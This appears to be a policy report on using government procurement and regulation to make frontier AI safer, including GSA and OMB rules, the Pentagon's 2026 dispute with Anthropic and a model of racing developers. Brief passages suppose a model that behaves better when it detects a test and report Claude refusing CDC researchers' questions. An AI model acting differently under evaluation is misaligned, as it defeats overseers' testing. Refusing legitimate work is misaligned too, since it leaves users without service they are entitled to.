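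Whether an AI developer extends a government's safety requirement to its other customers depends on the kind of requirement. A developer trains a model once and can copy it for nothing, so safety training done for the government will probably reach all its customers, unless it makes the model less useful to private ones. Monitoring, however, costs money with every use. If the government accounts for 0.3 percent of a developer's sales and a proportional share of use, monitoring all customers would cost more than 300 times as much as monitoring the government alone. Written instructions and filters are also easy to confine to one customer, so a developer that can meet a requirement with them will probably make a separate government version.

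### Cars and airbags

American carmakers of the early 1960s saw little profit in safety. According to the Federal Highway Administration, Ford marketed a car with many safety features in 1956, and when it didn't sell, the industry stopped mentioning safety in its sales pitches. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 88-515* (1964) then created a customer for safer cars by requiring the federal government to buy only passenger cars that met certain safety standards. As worded in the U.S. Code's *Prohibition on acquisition or purchase of motor vehicles by Federal Government* (2000), the law let the head of GSA, the federal purchasing agency, decide which "reasonable passenger safety devices" a car needed.

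GSA's purchasing standards reached the whole market mainly through regulation. In 1966 Congress gave the government power to set safety standards for all new cars, and regulators drew on GSA's list for the first ones. Nobody can tell how far the equipment would have spread if carmakers had been free to sell a safer car to the government and a cheaper one to everyone else. GSA's standards were still useful as a draft of the national rules, because carmakers had already had to work out how to meet them.

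GSA also found that a buyer with demanding requirements needs to be able to pay for them. Walberg (1968) describes Senate subcommittee testimony by the official in charge of GSA's car purchases, who was getting too few bids. By law, the government could pay no more than $1,500 for a sedan, and prices had risen. GSA was considering smaller cars and possibly, for the first time, foreign ones.

In the 1980s GSA tried again with airbags. Together with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, it ordered 5,000 1985 Ford Tempos with driver airbags. General Motors had opposed the requirement, but the government needed only one willing supplier. *Status of Two Department of Transportation Air Bag Projects* (1984), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, put the extra cost at about $1,050 per car, which NHTSA paid. GSA later bought another 1,500 cars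 for $12 million, or $8,000 each, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Government to Buy Cars Equipped With Air Bags*. A $1,050 airbag would be about 13% of that price.

The airbags worked well. Roberts (1989), in *Crash Experience of Government Sponsored Air Bag Vehicles Through March 31, 1989*, counted 167 crashes in which an airbag inflated, in either these cars or police cars that NHTSA had fitted with airbags. In those crashes, fourteen drivers had moderate to serious injuries and none had worse. Another driver died when a crash with a truck destroyed the car's electrical system before the airbag could inflate. Two airbags went off in parked, empty cars, and the designers changed both systems to prevent a recurrence. The GAO had warned that the project would be too small to measure how many injuries airbags prevent, but expected it to show whether manufacturers could produce them reliably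 and whether drivers would accept them.

An official at the Department of Transportation hoped the order would encourage manufacturers to offer the airbag "to anyone who wants to buy it", but it spread more slowly than that. *Supplemental Driver Airbag System*, a technical paper on Ford's design, describes the system as available to commercial fleets, so other large buyers could now get it, though ordinary families apparently could not. The airbag's price of $1,050 a car gave Ford good reason to keep a separate version.

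Regulation again makes it hard to tell what effect the purchase had. Automotive Fleet's *An Estimated 15,000 Saved by Airbags in Last 20 Years* (2004) reports that the transportation secretary signed an order in July 1984 requiring driver's airbags or automatic seat belts in all vehicles by 1989. GSA's first cars weren't due until October 1984, so their safety record can't have led to the order. It may have helped carmakers choose airbags over automatic belts, but neither the crash figures nor the dates can show whether it did.

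### Green buildings in California

The best evidence that purchasing standards spread without regulation comes from construction. In *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, Simcoe and Toffel (2014) studied Californian cities that required their own new buildings to meet an environmental standard, usually LEED. LEED is a voluntary rating, run by a non-profit, that awards points for features such as energy efficiency. They excluded cities that also imposed green rules on private builders, and tested whether private developers in the remaining cities registered more buildings for LEED anyway.

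The study compared 26 such cities with 180 others of similar size and with similar numbers of Toyota Prius purchases, used as a measure of environmental concern. Between 2001 and 2008, the cities with a purchasing rule had about 2.1 more private registrations a year, or roughly 30 percent more. Cities that had no rule but bordered one that did had 12 percent more registrations than similar cities elsewhere.

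The result for neighbouring cities is more convincing than the result for the cities that adopted the rule. A city that adopts a green rule might also approve green projects faster, which would attract private builders whatever the city bought, but it can't speed up approvals in neighbouring cities. When Simcoe and Toffel followed each city over time instead of comparing totals, the increase remained statistically significant only for the neighbours.

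They think the rules broke a deadlock. Builders didn't want to plan green buildings until local architects and contractors knew the standard, and architects didn't want to study for the LEED exam until they had clients. A city that promised to build green gave them clients. The number of accredited professionals rose by about 22 percent in cities with a rule (this estimate is less certain) and by 10 percent in neighbouring ones. If the rules had worked by publicising LEED, they would probably have had more effect in cities with many Priuses, where more people would have cared, but they didn't.

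Simcoe and Toffel warn against assuming the same effect where the government buys little, where meeting the standard brings few direct benefits, or where the standard is already mature. In construction, governments paid for 26 percent of maintenance and repair work, and LEED buildings earned rents 3 to 5 percent higher. In frontier AI, the government is a far smaller buyer, since the known federal contracts provide under 1 percent of a developer's sales. Meeting a safety standard also brings a developer few direct benefits when safety mainly protects outsiders, because no customer will pay extra to protect them.

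The third condition is more favourable because AI safety standards are still new. Testing firms could play the role of the architects. Few companies will train staff to evaluate frontier models until someone pays for evaluations, and private customers cannot demand independent evaluations if hardly anyone offers them. A government that paid for many evaluations could help create a supply that other customers could use, even if its purchases of models remained small.

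### Quality that a contract cannot describe

Much of what makes an AI model safe is harder to check than whether a building has insulation or an airbag inflates in a crash test. This limits what a government buyer can demand.

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) uses private prisons to analyse this problem. A contractor can invest in cutting costs or improving quality, but the contract can't describe every part of quality precisely enough for a court to enforce. Suppose a company runs a prison for a fixed fee, under a contract that specifies the number of guards but not how good they are at calming a fight. If the company replaces experienced guards with cheaper ones, it might save $500,000 a year while the extra violence does $800,000 of harm. Society loses $300,000 overall, but the company keeps the saving, suffers none of the harm and hasn't broken its contract.

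A public employee who runs the prison has less reason to do this, because the savings belong to the government. The employee also has less reason to look for improvements than a contractor, who can negotiate a higher fee for them. Hart and colleagues therefore accept some contracting out, but consider it a bad idea when cutting costs can do a lot of damage that the contract cannot rule out.

A dangerous model could pass an agency's tests. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful once in 100,000 tasks. An agency that tries it on 10,000 tasks has a 90 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. If the agency then gives it a million tasks a month, it can expect about ten incidents each month. To have a 95 percent chance of catching the problem beforehand, the agency would need about 300,000 test tasks that resemble its real work. Even that might fail if the model can tell a test from real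 work and behaves better in tests. The contract can require a score on a named test, but a court could not easily enforce a requirement that the model never behave dangerously in situations nobody thought of.

Unlike the prison company, which cuts quality because of its contract, a frontier developer earns so little from the government that any cuts it makes have other causes, mainly competition from rivals. The contract still can't stop those cuts. Paying by use instead of a fixed price, as federal agencies now do for ChatGPT, doesn't help either, because a developer earns the same from a task whether or not it tested the model thoroughly.

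To reduce the problem, a buyer can have someone other than the developer test the model, using tasks the developer has never seen and so could not have trained it to pass. The buyer can also demand that evaluators see how the developer works, including its training methods, security and record of past incidents. A contract can then specify part of the quality that was hidden, much as a prison contract could require a certain amount of training for guards. But a developer can follow every required step and still produce a dangerous model if the steps are the wrong ones.

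Liability would give the developer its own reason to find dangers that the contract doesn't mention, though it offers little protection against the worst catastrophes. The prospect of repeat business also has limits. An agency can refuse to renew a contract after an accident, but if the danger causes an accident once in ten years and contracts last two years, a careless developer will probably get its renewals.

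The government could also share the cost of safety work. If a safety test costs $1 million, a developer paid a fixed price saves all of it by skipping the test, but one reimbursed for 80 percent saves only $200,000. Dalen and Moen, in *The Proper Scope of Governments When Costs Are Contractible*, extend the model of Hart and colleagues to such contracts. In their version, cost sharing has a drawback because a private firm's managers may run up costs for their own benefit or to subsidise other parts of the business. A developer might, for example, charge the government for research that mainly makes its commercial products more capable.

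### American civilian rules for AI

The federal government has not adopted a general safety standard for the models it buys. It has four sets of rules for civilian agencies, three from the White House Office of Management and Budget and one from the General Services Administration. The White House's purchasing rules do not cover national security systems, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic concerned its own terms for military use.

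| Rule | What it mainly requires | Does it concern safety? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21, on use | Tests and human oversight where AI affects people's rights or safety | Yes, the safety of uses | In force since April 2025 |
| M-25-22, on purchase | Tests before purchase and monitoring afterwards | Partly | In force; applies to contracts tendered since the end of September 2025 |
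| M-26-04, on "unbiased AI" | Truthful and politically neutral language models | Only incidentally | In force until December 2027, unless extended |
| GSA clause | Protection of government data, human oversight, reports of incidents | Partly | In force since 19 October 2026; formal rulemaking to follow |

M-25-21 covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect things like people's rights, access to public services or physical safety. This would include an AI that decides who gets a housing benefit but not one that tidies up emails. According to ML Strategies, a consultancy, agencies' duties include testing the AI before use and writing impact assessments. The National Law Review adds that people must have a way to appeal, and that agencies must stop or pause any high-impact use that breaks the rules. Agencies can waive these requirements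 but must publicly report that they did so and why.

The Biden administration's M-24-10 set rules similar to those in M-25-21, but the Federation of American Scientists describes the earlier rules as less flexible and less dependent on each agency's choices. Both sets of rules bind agencies and affect developers only indirectly. Developers should find it easier to sell to agencies if their models are easy to test and oversee, but M-25-21 does not require them to make their next models safer.

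The companion memo on buying, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), comes closer to the remedies for hidden quality. In it, the budget office's director tells agencies to test AI systems before choosing one, as far as practicable. Contracts must let agencies keep testing afterwards. Agencies must use their own data in independent evaluations, and the data should resemble their real work and stay hidden from the supplier. The supplier must give them enough time and access. Agencies may instead let the supplier run the tests if they watch closely and get detailed results.

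These terms are meant to establish whether a system suits the agency's purpose. A tax office would test whether a model answers tax questions correctly and protects taxpayers' data, but it would have no particular reason to test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Vought also encourages agencies to require that each new version meet performance standards before the supplier installs it, and to return to the old version if it fails. That could slow a hasty release to the government, but the supplier could still sell the new version to everyone else immediately.

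### Unbiased AI and the GSA clause

The rules on "unbiased AI" show the government using its purchases to influence how models behave, though for a purpose other than safety. They carry out President Trump's July 2025 order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) states that language models bought by agencies must be truthful, which includes admitting uncertainty, and must not favour "ideological dogmas". If a supplier refuses to correct a violation, the agency can terminate its contract.

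To show that a model complies, suppliers must provide an acceptable use policy, instructions for users, a way to report problems and a "card" describing the model. Cards often include the risks a developer has identified and what it did about them, so agencies will receive some safety information they could use to compare suppliers. Agencies that want more can ask about training, bias tests and any changes made to comply with non-federal laws. A developer that adds a safeguard because of European or state law might therefore have to disclose it, which could make the safeguard look suspicious to an administration that dislikes such laws.

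A letter from the Department of Energy (2026) describes truth-seeking and neutrality as principles that agencies must enforce when they buy language models. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to change their purchasing policies. Vought mentions extra system instructions, which tell a model how to respond, among the controls that an agency might ask about. A developer could use such instructions to make the government's version more neutral without retraining the model or changing it for anyone else, so private customers may notice little difference.

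GSA's clause was the most ambitious in its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which was written for contracts to buy AI capabilities. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) noted that the draft would override sellers' own terms of service. It also banned AI components from foreign companies outright, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). Sellers objected, and GSA dropped the ban in June. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the changes in the second draft but still called some duties unworkable for developers who publish their models for anyone to download.

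GSA issued the final version on 28 September. It applies when an agency buys a system that has a language model as an important feature and will receive or produce government data. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" has mostly disappeared, and that contractors now have to make "reasonable efforts" to build a model that answers factual questions accurately. But the memo on unbiased AI still applies to agencies, so they may have to add a political neutrality requirement themselves.

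Several of the final terms could improve safety. The government may test a model for safety as well as bias, and may suspend its use at any time. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* describes requirements for human oversight and for a record of the steps AI agents take. Contractors must report security incidents that may affect government data within 72 hours. They may not train models on that data without permission, which reduces the head start a contract might otherwise give its winner. Resellers are responsible even for models that another company built, as Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) points out, so they will have to get the necessary information from developers.

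Nevertheless, the clause appears to set no minimum level of safety for a model, so a developer can't know in advance what would satisfy the government. The financial threat is also small. FedScoop reports that if the government ends a contract because of the contractor's failure, the contractor is liable for shutdown costs of at most 25 percent of the order. On a $2 million order that is $500,000, which a developer with a run rate of $65 billion earns in about four minutes. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) found that some commenters on the drafts were relieved by the final version but still worried about how it would work in practice.

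All these rules also apply only to systems that agencies use or buy, so they do not cover dangers that arise inside a developer's own research, such as the attack on Hugging Face. A purchasing rule could cover those dangers by requiring a developer to prove, before it sells anything to an agency, that it contains its research models securely. The memo on unbiased AI already lets agencies ask how a developer trained its model, so asking how the developer contained the model during training would be a modest extension.

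### Secret tests and public standards

In a 2008 document that Simcoe and Toffel quote, the European Commission justified its green purchasing policy partly as a way to encourage "the use of green standards in private procurement". The American AI rules are less ambitious. They aim mainly to get agencies a good product at a good price without tying them to one supplier, and any increase in the safety of models sold to private customers is a side effect.

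A green building standard can spread because it is public, so a private builder can ask for the same LEED rating as a city does. If an agency tests a model on its own secret data, the test is harder to cheat on, but the result means little to anyone else. With a public standard, suppliers may aim just above the pass mark. Simcoe and Toffel note that a sharp cutoff could even reduce the supply of green goods if some suppliers would otherwise have exceeded it.

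A government could hire an independent laboratory that keeps its test tasks secret but publishes which models passed and how well they did. Developers would have less opportunity to train for the test, and private customers could demand the same result in their own contracts. Publishing detailed scores would also give developers a reason to do better than the minimum, provided the laboratory scored only safety and did not turn the results into another ranking of capability.

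## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over terms of use

Sellers can set conditions too. In 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic from its supply chain after the company refused to drop two limits on how the military could use its model, Claude. The Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use", a contract term that lets the government use a model for any purpose the law allows, including those the seller would otherwise forbid.

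### From negotiation to exclusion

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin sets out the history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Its terms were looser than the commercial ones and allowed offensive hacking, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human control. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance while those limits were in place.

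In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. From December to March its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft wording with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering.

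In a memo of 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then extended the demand to every supplier, telling officials to put "any lawful use" language in all Pentagon AI contracts within 180 days. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026), an article in the legal publication *Lawfare*, quotes his view that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

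At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth followed with the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. On 4 March, Anthropic received formal notices under two statutes, and that morning Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

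The military reportedly kept using Claude in the war with Iran. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that commanders relied on it so heavily that, if Anthropic withdrew it, the administration would use government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready.

### Why the two courts disagreed

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts, and filed both cases on 9 March.

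| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Does it require a bad motive? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
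| Result | Designation unlawful, 27 August | Exclusion upheld 2–1, 25 September |

Lin found that section 3252 provided no basis for the designation. She read the law as aimed at covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly (Mondaq, 2026). The government conceded that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors from all commercial dealings with the company.

She also found that the government should have given Anthropic a chance to respond before acting, because the company could have corrected a basic mistake. Michael wrote in the four-page memo justifying the designation that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. But Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not dispute, that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. To change anything, the company must train a new model, which the Pentagon tests before use.

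On free speech, Lin held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. In his memo, Michael cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. The government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused privately. Lin was not persuaded, because the Pentagon had accepted similar limits for two years and Hegseth threatened the designation only after the dispute became public. She rejected a separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and accepted that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes.

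Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the majority decided that "manipulate" does not always imply bad intent, so training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulating it. On that reading, a carmaker that openly limits its vans' top speed to prevent accidents manipulates their design. The judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They also said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the other statute.

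The appeals court asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved doubts in the government's favour because national security was at stake. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the court relied on two incidents. In one, Claude refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency. In the other, Anthropic objected that a possible military operation would break its terms of use.

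Lin had considered what appear to be the same incidents and given them little weight. The agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked with it to fix the problem. The objection was a remark that an unnamed Anthropic executive made to another supplier. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object.

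The two courts also disagreed over the Constitution, which the difference between the statutes does not explain. Katsas found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its advocacy, and that notifying the company promptly and letting it contest the decision was fair enough. Lin was also judging posts by Trump and Hegseth that contained insults and a ban on unrelated business, which made retaliation easier to find. Even so, the courts' conclusions about the Pentagon's motive are hard to reconcile.

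Henderson thought Congress had meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that a contractor must now "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, either by the same three judges or by the full court. It argued that the ruling turns a law against hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026). The court had not announced a decision two days later, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case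 Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse bases this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

The exclusion covers the Pentagon and its contractors' work for it, but not other agencies. Its reach within defence work is uncertain because, as Steptoe noted in October, the Pentagon had not posted the formal order it needs to apply the exclusion broadly.

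### May a supplier limit what an army does?

A commander needs to know before a battle whether a tool will work. An AI system that helps aim interceptors at incoming missiles might refuse to work because its developer trained it to reject anything that resembles autonomous killing. If it refused two minutes before impact, people could die, even if the developer fixed the fault soon afterwards. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage". Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had suggested the Pentagon could call them in real time to request an exception. A commander with two minutes left could not rely on getting one in time.

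The Pentagon later stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model. According to Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*, Anthropic told the appeals court that Hegseth now feared the company would secretly build limits into a model before delivering it. This argument is more serious, because a buyer can no more test a model for every rare refusal than for every rare danger. The government conceded to Lin that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other opaque model. But the Pentagon could reply that Anthropic, unlike its rivals, had told officials which lawful tasks it didn't want Claude to perform.

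Its other argument is that elected officials should decide how the military uses AI, because voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can vote out Anthropic's board. An army with 50 suppliers, each with its own list of forbidden uses, would have to comply with 50 private policies. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a lawyer at the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier selling the military a critical tool and keeping control over its lawful uses.

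The Pentagon also denied wanting to do what Anthropic feared. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the Pentagon does not want weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. If so, Anthropic's two limits would have restricted the Pentagon little in practice. But they would still have given a supplier a say in how the military used its AI, and left the two sides to argue about how much human involvement is enough.

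Anthropic replied that it was not trying to run military operations. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* quotes Amodei as saying the limits covered "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". A supplier can say its product is unsafe for a particular use without taking command of the operation. Amodei argued that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and that Anthropic had learned how the model fails by training and testing it.

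He objected to surveillance on the grounds that the law has not kept up with AI. For example, an agency might lawfully obtain millions of people's scattered records, more than any human staff could read. If a model could combine those records into a profile of each person, a promise to stay within the law would protect people less than it used to.

Anthropic's strongest point is that the Pentagon didn't have to buy Claude. Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. When Lin first blocked the government's measures in March, she wrote that it "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*.

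The Pentagon's fear that Claude might refuse a task in battle is a good reason to drop Claude and keep it out of weapons that contractors build, but a poor reason to remove it from the housing finance agency or stop an aircraft maker from using it on civilian jets. The argument that elected officials should set military policy also has a gap, because a contract that permits "any lawful use" leaves the choice to the executive wherever Congress has not legislated. The government undermined its claim that Anthropic was a security threat by threatening to compel the company to supply Claude, and by negotiating with it after making that claim. These actions are evidence about the government's motives, but they do not settle whether a supplier should have a say in military policy.

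### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of Hegseth's post. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted that the deal was "rushed". Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and some users boycotted OpenAI, before Altman announced amendments to the deal by 2 March. The table draws on Tillipman and on Lin's order, and for OpenAI it includes only what the company had disclosed by March.

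| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Any lawful use, with two exceptions | Any lawful use, with references to existing law and Pentagon policy |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Autonomous weapons | Prohibited | Governed by existing Pentagon policy |
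| Use by military intelligence agencies | Allowed within the limits | Requires a new agreement |
| Control after deployment | None | OpenAI says it runs the model in its own cloud setup, with filters and monitoring |

Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, argues that the two companies' terms differ mainly in who interprets the limits. Anthropic reportedly wanted explicit prohibitions that it could enforce itself, while OpenAI's limits refer to laws and policies that the Pentagon interprets. OpenAI says the contract fixes these rules as they stood when it signed, but Tillipman notes that nobody can check how this works without the full text.

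The word "intentionally" gives the Pentagon more latitude. Suppose an analyst asks a model to map a foreign suspect's contacts, and the answer includes detailed profiles of 300 Americans. The Pentagon could say the profiles were an accidental by-product and therefore not covered by the ban. If OpenAI disagreed, it would probably have to argue its case months or years later. It could also withdraw its model, but too late to prevent the use it objected to. The Pentagon's reported plans for keeping Claude also suggest that it might not let a supplier leave in wartime.

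OpenAI's filters may protect people better than its contract does, because a filter can block a task before the model performs it. But if the task is lawful, the contract may entitle the Pentagon to have it done. In his memo, Hegseth tells officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Altman told staff he hoped that having the best models would make the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them".

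Tillipman thinks the government accepted OpenAI's structure because it removes the risk that a supplier will disable a model during an operation. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's description, since a company that controls access and updates its own filters can interrupt a military task more easily than Anthropic could. The Pentagon more clearly gained the final say over what the limits mean.

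She objects more broadly to what she calls "regulation by contract". Unlike a statute, a contract doesn't go through public debate and binds only those who sign it. The parties can also rewrite it quickly, as OpenAI and the Pentagon did within days. She wants Congress and the courts to answer questions about surveillance and lethal targeting. Anthropic's terms would not satisfy her objection, because they would also have settled public questions in a private agreement.

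### The price of refusing

Losing its Pentagon agreement would have cost Anthropic little, since even the $200 million ceiling was a fraction of 1 percent of its sales. The company stood to lose much more revenue from other customers. Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be ten times the ceiling, or about 3 percent of Anthropic's run rate in July. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns, and one partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

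The company made these forecasts itself, for a lawsuit in which large losses helped its case. The appeals court saw a smaller risk in April, when it refused to suspend the Pentagon's exclusion of the company. It referred to a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

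The dispute did not visibly hurt Anthropic's total revenue, and the government cited press reports from April and June that revenue was growing. But Lin had blocked the broad measures on 26 March, less than a month after Trump and Hegseth announced them, so she thought later growth was weak evidence about the harm they would have done. The narrower exclusion from Pentagon work stayed in force throughout, and Anthropic could evidently afford it, although the company might have grown faster without it. Nobody knows whether Anthropic would have survived Hegseth's boycott financially.

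Refusing also brought Anthropic some commercial benefit. The boycott of OpenAI helped make Claude the most downloaded app in Apple's App Store, at least for a while. OpenAI gained a Pentagon deal just as Anthropic lost its place, but the deal drew public anger and OpenAI had to amend the terms. Mondaq reports that other developers quickly promoted their models for defence and classified work. Altman expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want."

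That expectation makes it harder for any developer to keep its limits. Suppose three developers would each earn $100 million a year from military work. If one keeps its limits and the others drop theirs, those two can earn $150 million each, and the military can still do everything the first developer wanted to prevent. If all three refuse, the Pentagon must accept the limits or do without their models, but any one of them could earn $300 million by being the only one to drop its limits. A law against the disputed uses would apply to every developer, so one that wanted the limits would no longer lose sales by keeping them.

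### What the dispute means for safer models

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over the permitted uses of Claude, not the model's safety, though Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons involved both. Lin's account of the negotiations contains no demand that Anthropic test Claude less or release new models sooner.

The appeals court's ruling could affect model safety more directly. Developers routinely train models to refuse dangerous requests, and the majority treated trained refusals as a form of manipulation that can support an exclusion. A developer that wants defence contracts now has a reason to train fewer refusals into its models, or at least into the version it sells to the military. The effect may be modest, because the court also relied on Anthropic's willingness to enforce contract limits through training, and a developer that accepts any lawful use would give the Pentagon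 less reason for suspicion.

Developers also have a reason to go faster. On 7 April, a month after the designation, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model for defensive cybersecurity work. White House officials were soon discussing collaboration with the company, and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy the model, according to news reports cited by Lin. Altman similarly hoped that the government would tolerate OpenAI's filters if the company had the best models. One episode and one remark are thin evidence, but a developer that expects the government to accept limits only from the leader will want to lead, even if it wants those limits out of caution.

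## Control over testing and release

A developer that turns down a government contract loses one customer, but a regulator can stop it from supplying its model to any customer. Regulators therefore have power even over developers that have no interest in government work. How much this power slows the race depends on how many developers a rule binds and whether the rule limits their speed.

### Binding one developer or all of them

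Gan's model of three racing developers shows how much the number of restricted developers matters. At first, each developer spends half its computing power on making models more capable, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. Gan then holds either one developer or all three to a lower share and lets any unrestricted rivals adjust theirs.

| Research share under the rule | Rivals' share if the rule binds one developer | Probability of catastrophe, one bound | Probability of catastrophe, all bound |
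|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

The last row shows the pace the three developers would choose together. If only one developer adopts it, risk falls by just 27 percent as much as it would under a common rule. The other two keep racing each other, though somewhat more slowly, because each now has almost an even chance of winning the prize and therefore more to lose in a catastrophe.

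Gan doesn't report what the developers would earn in these cases, but the paper's payoff formula gives rough figures for the 0.06 percent rule. These figures are based on a value of 1 for each business and 3 for the prize, adjusted for the wait and the chance that a catastrophe destroys everything.

| | Restricted developer | Each rival |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rule binds one developer | 0.4 | 1.0 |
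| Rule binds all three | 1.6 | 1.6 |

A developer restricted alone would finish about four years after its rivals and have roughly a 1 percent chance of the prize. Its rivals' expected earnings would double, partly because the restricted developer has made the world safer for them. The restricted developer would therefore gain a lot from getting the same rule applied to everyone. It could also be tempted to encourage a rule that binds only a competitor.

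A common rule needs enforcement because each developer would still gain by secretly speeding up. Gan concludes that developers would not keep a voluntary promise to go slowly.

### Safety requirements without a speed limit

Most AI rules require tests and safeguards but let developers choose their own speed. In Gan's model, developers that must raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent of their computing power respond by racing faster, as they do with paid safety tests. They raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls only to 53.6 percent. Gan's equations imply that it would have fallen to about 46 percent if the research share had stayed the same, so the faster race cancels roughly a quarter of the benefit.

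Making safety research more productive has a similar effect to doing more of it. If each unit of safety research produced 25 percent more knowledge, the risk would fall to 63 percent with developers' speed unchanged, but only to 66 percent once they had sped up.

The requirement is still worth having because it reduces the risk slightly more than one developer's near-complete stop does, and nobody has to drop out of the race. The offset may also be smaller in practice than in the model. Developers in Gan's model can spend a quarter of their computing power on safety and the rest on research, leaving none to serve customers, because the model omits customer revenue. A real company that did this would soon run out of money. Combining the safety requirement with a common rule on research shares would reduce the risk much further, to 4.1 percent.

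### American interventions in 2026

The US government tried to influence the testing and release of frontier models five times between June and September 2026. Only one of these attempts legally compelled a developer to do anything.

| Date | Measure | What was binding | Who was mainly affected | Who probably gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive order on access before release | Deadlines for agencies, nothing for developers | Developers of models that are good at hacking | Agencies and selected partners that want early access |
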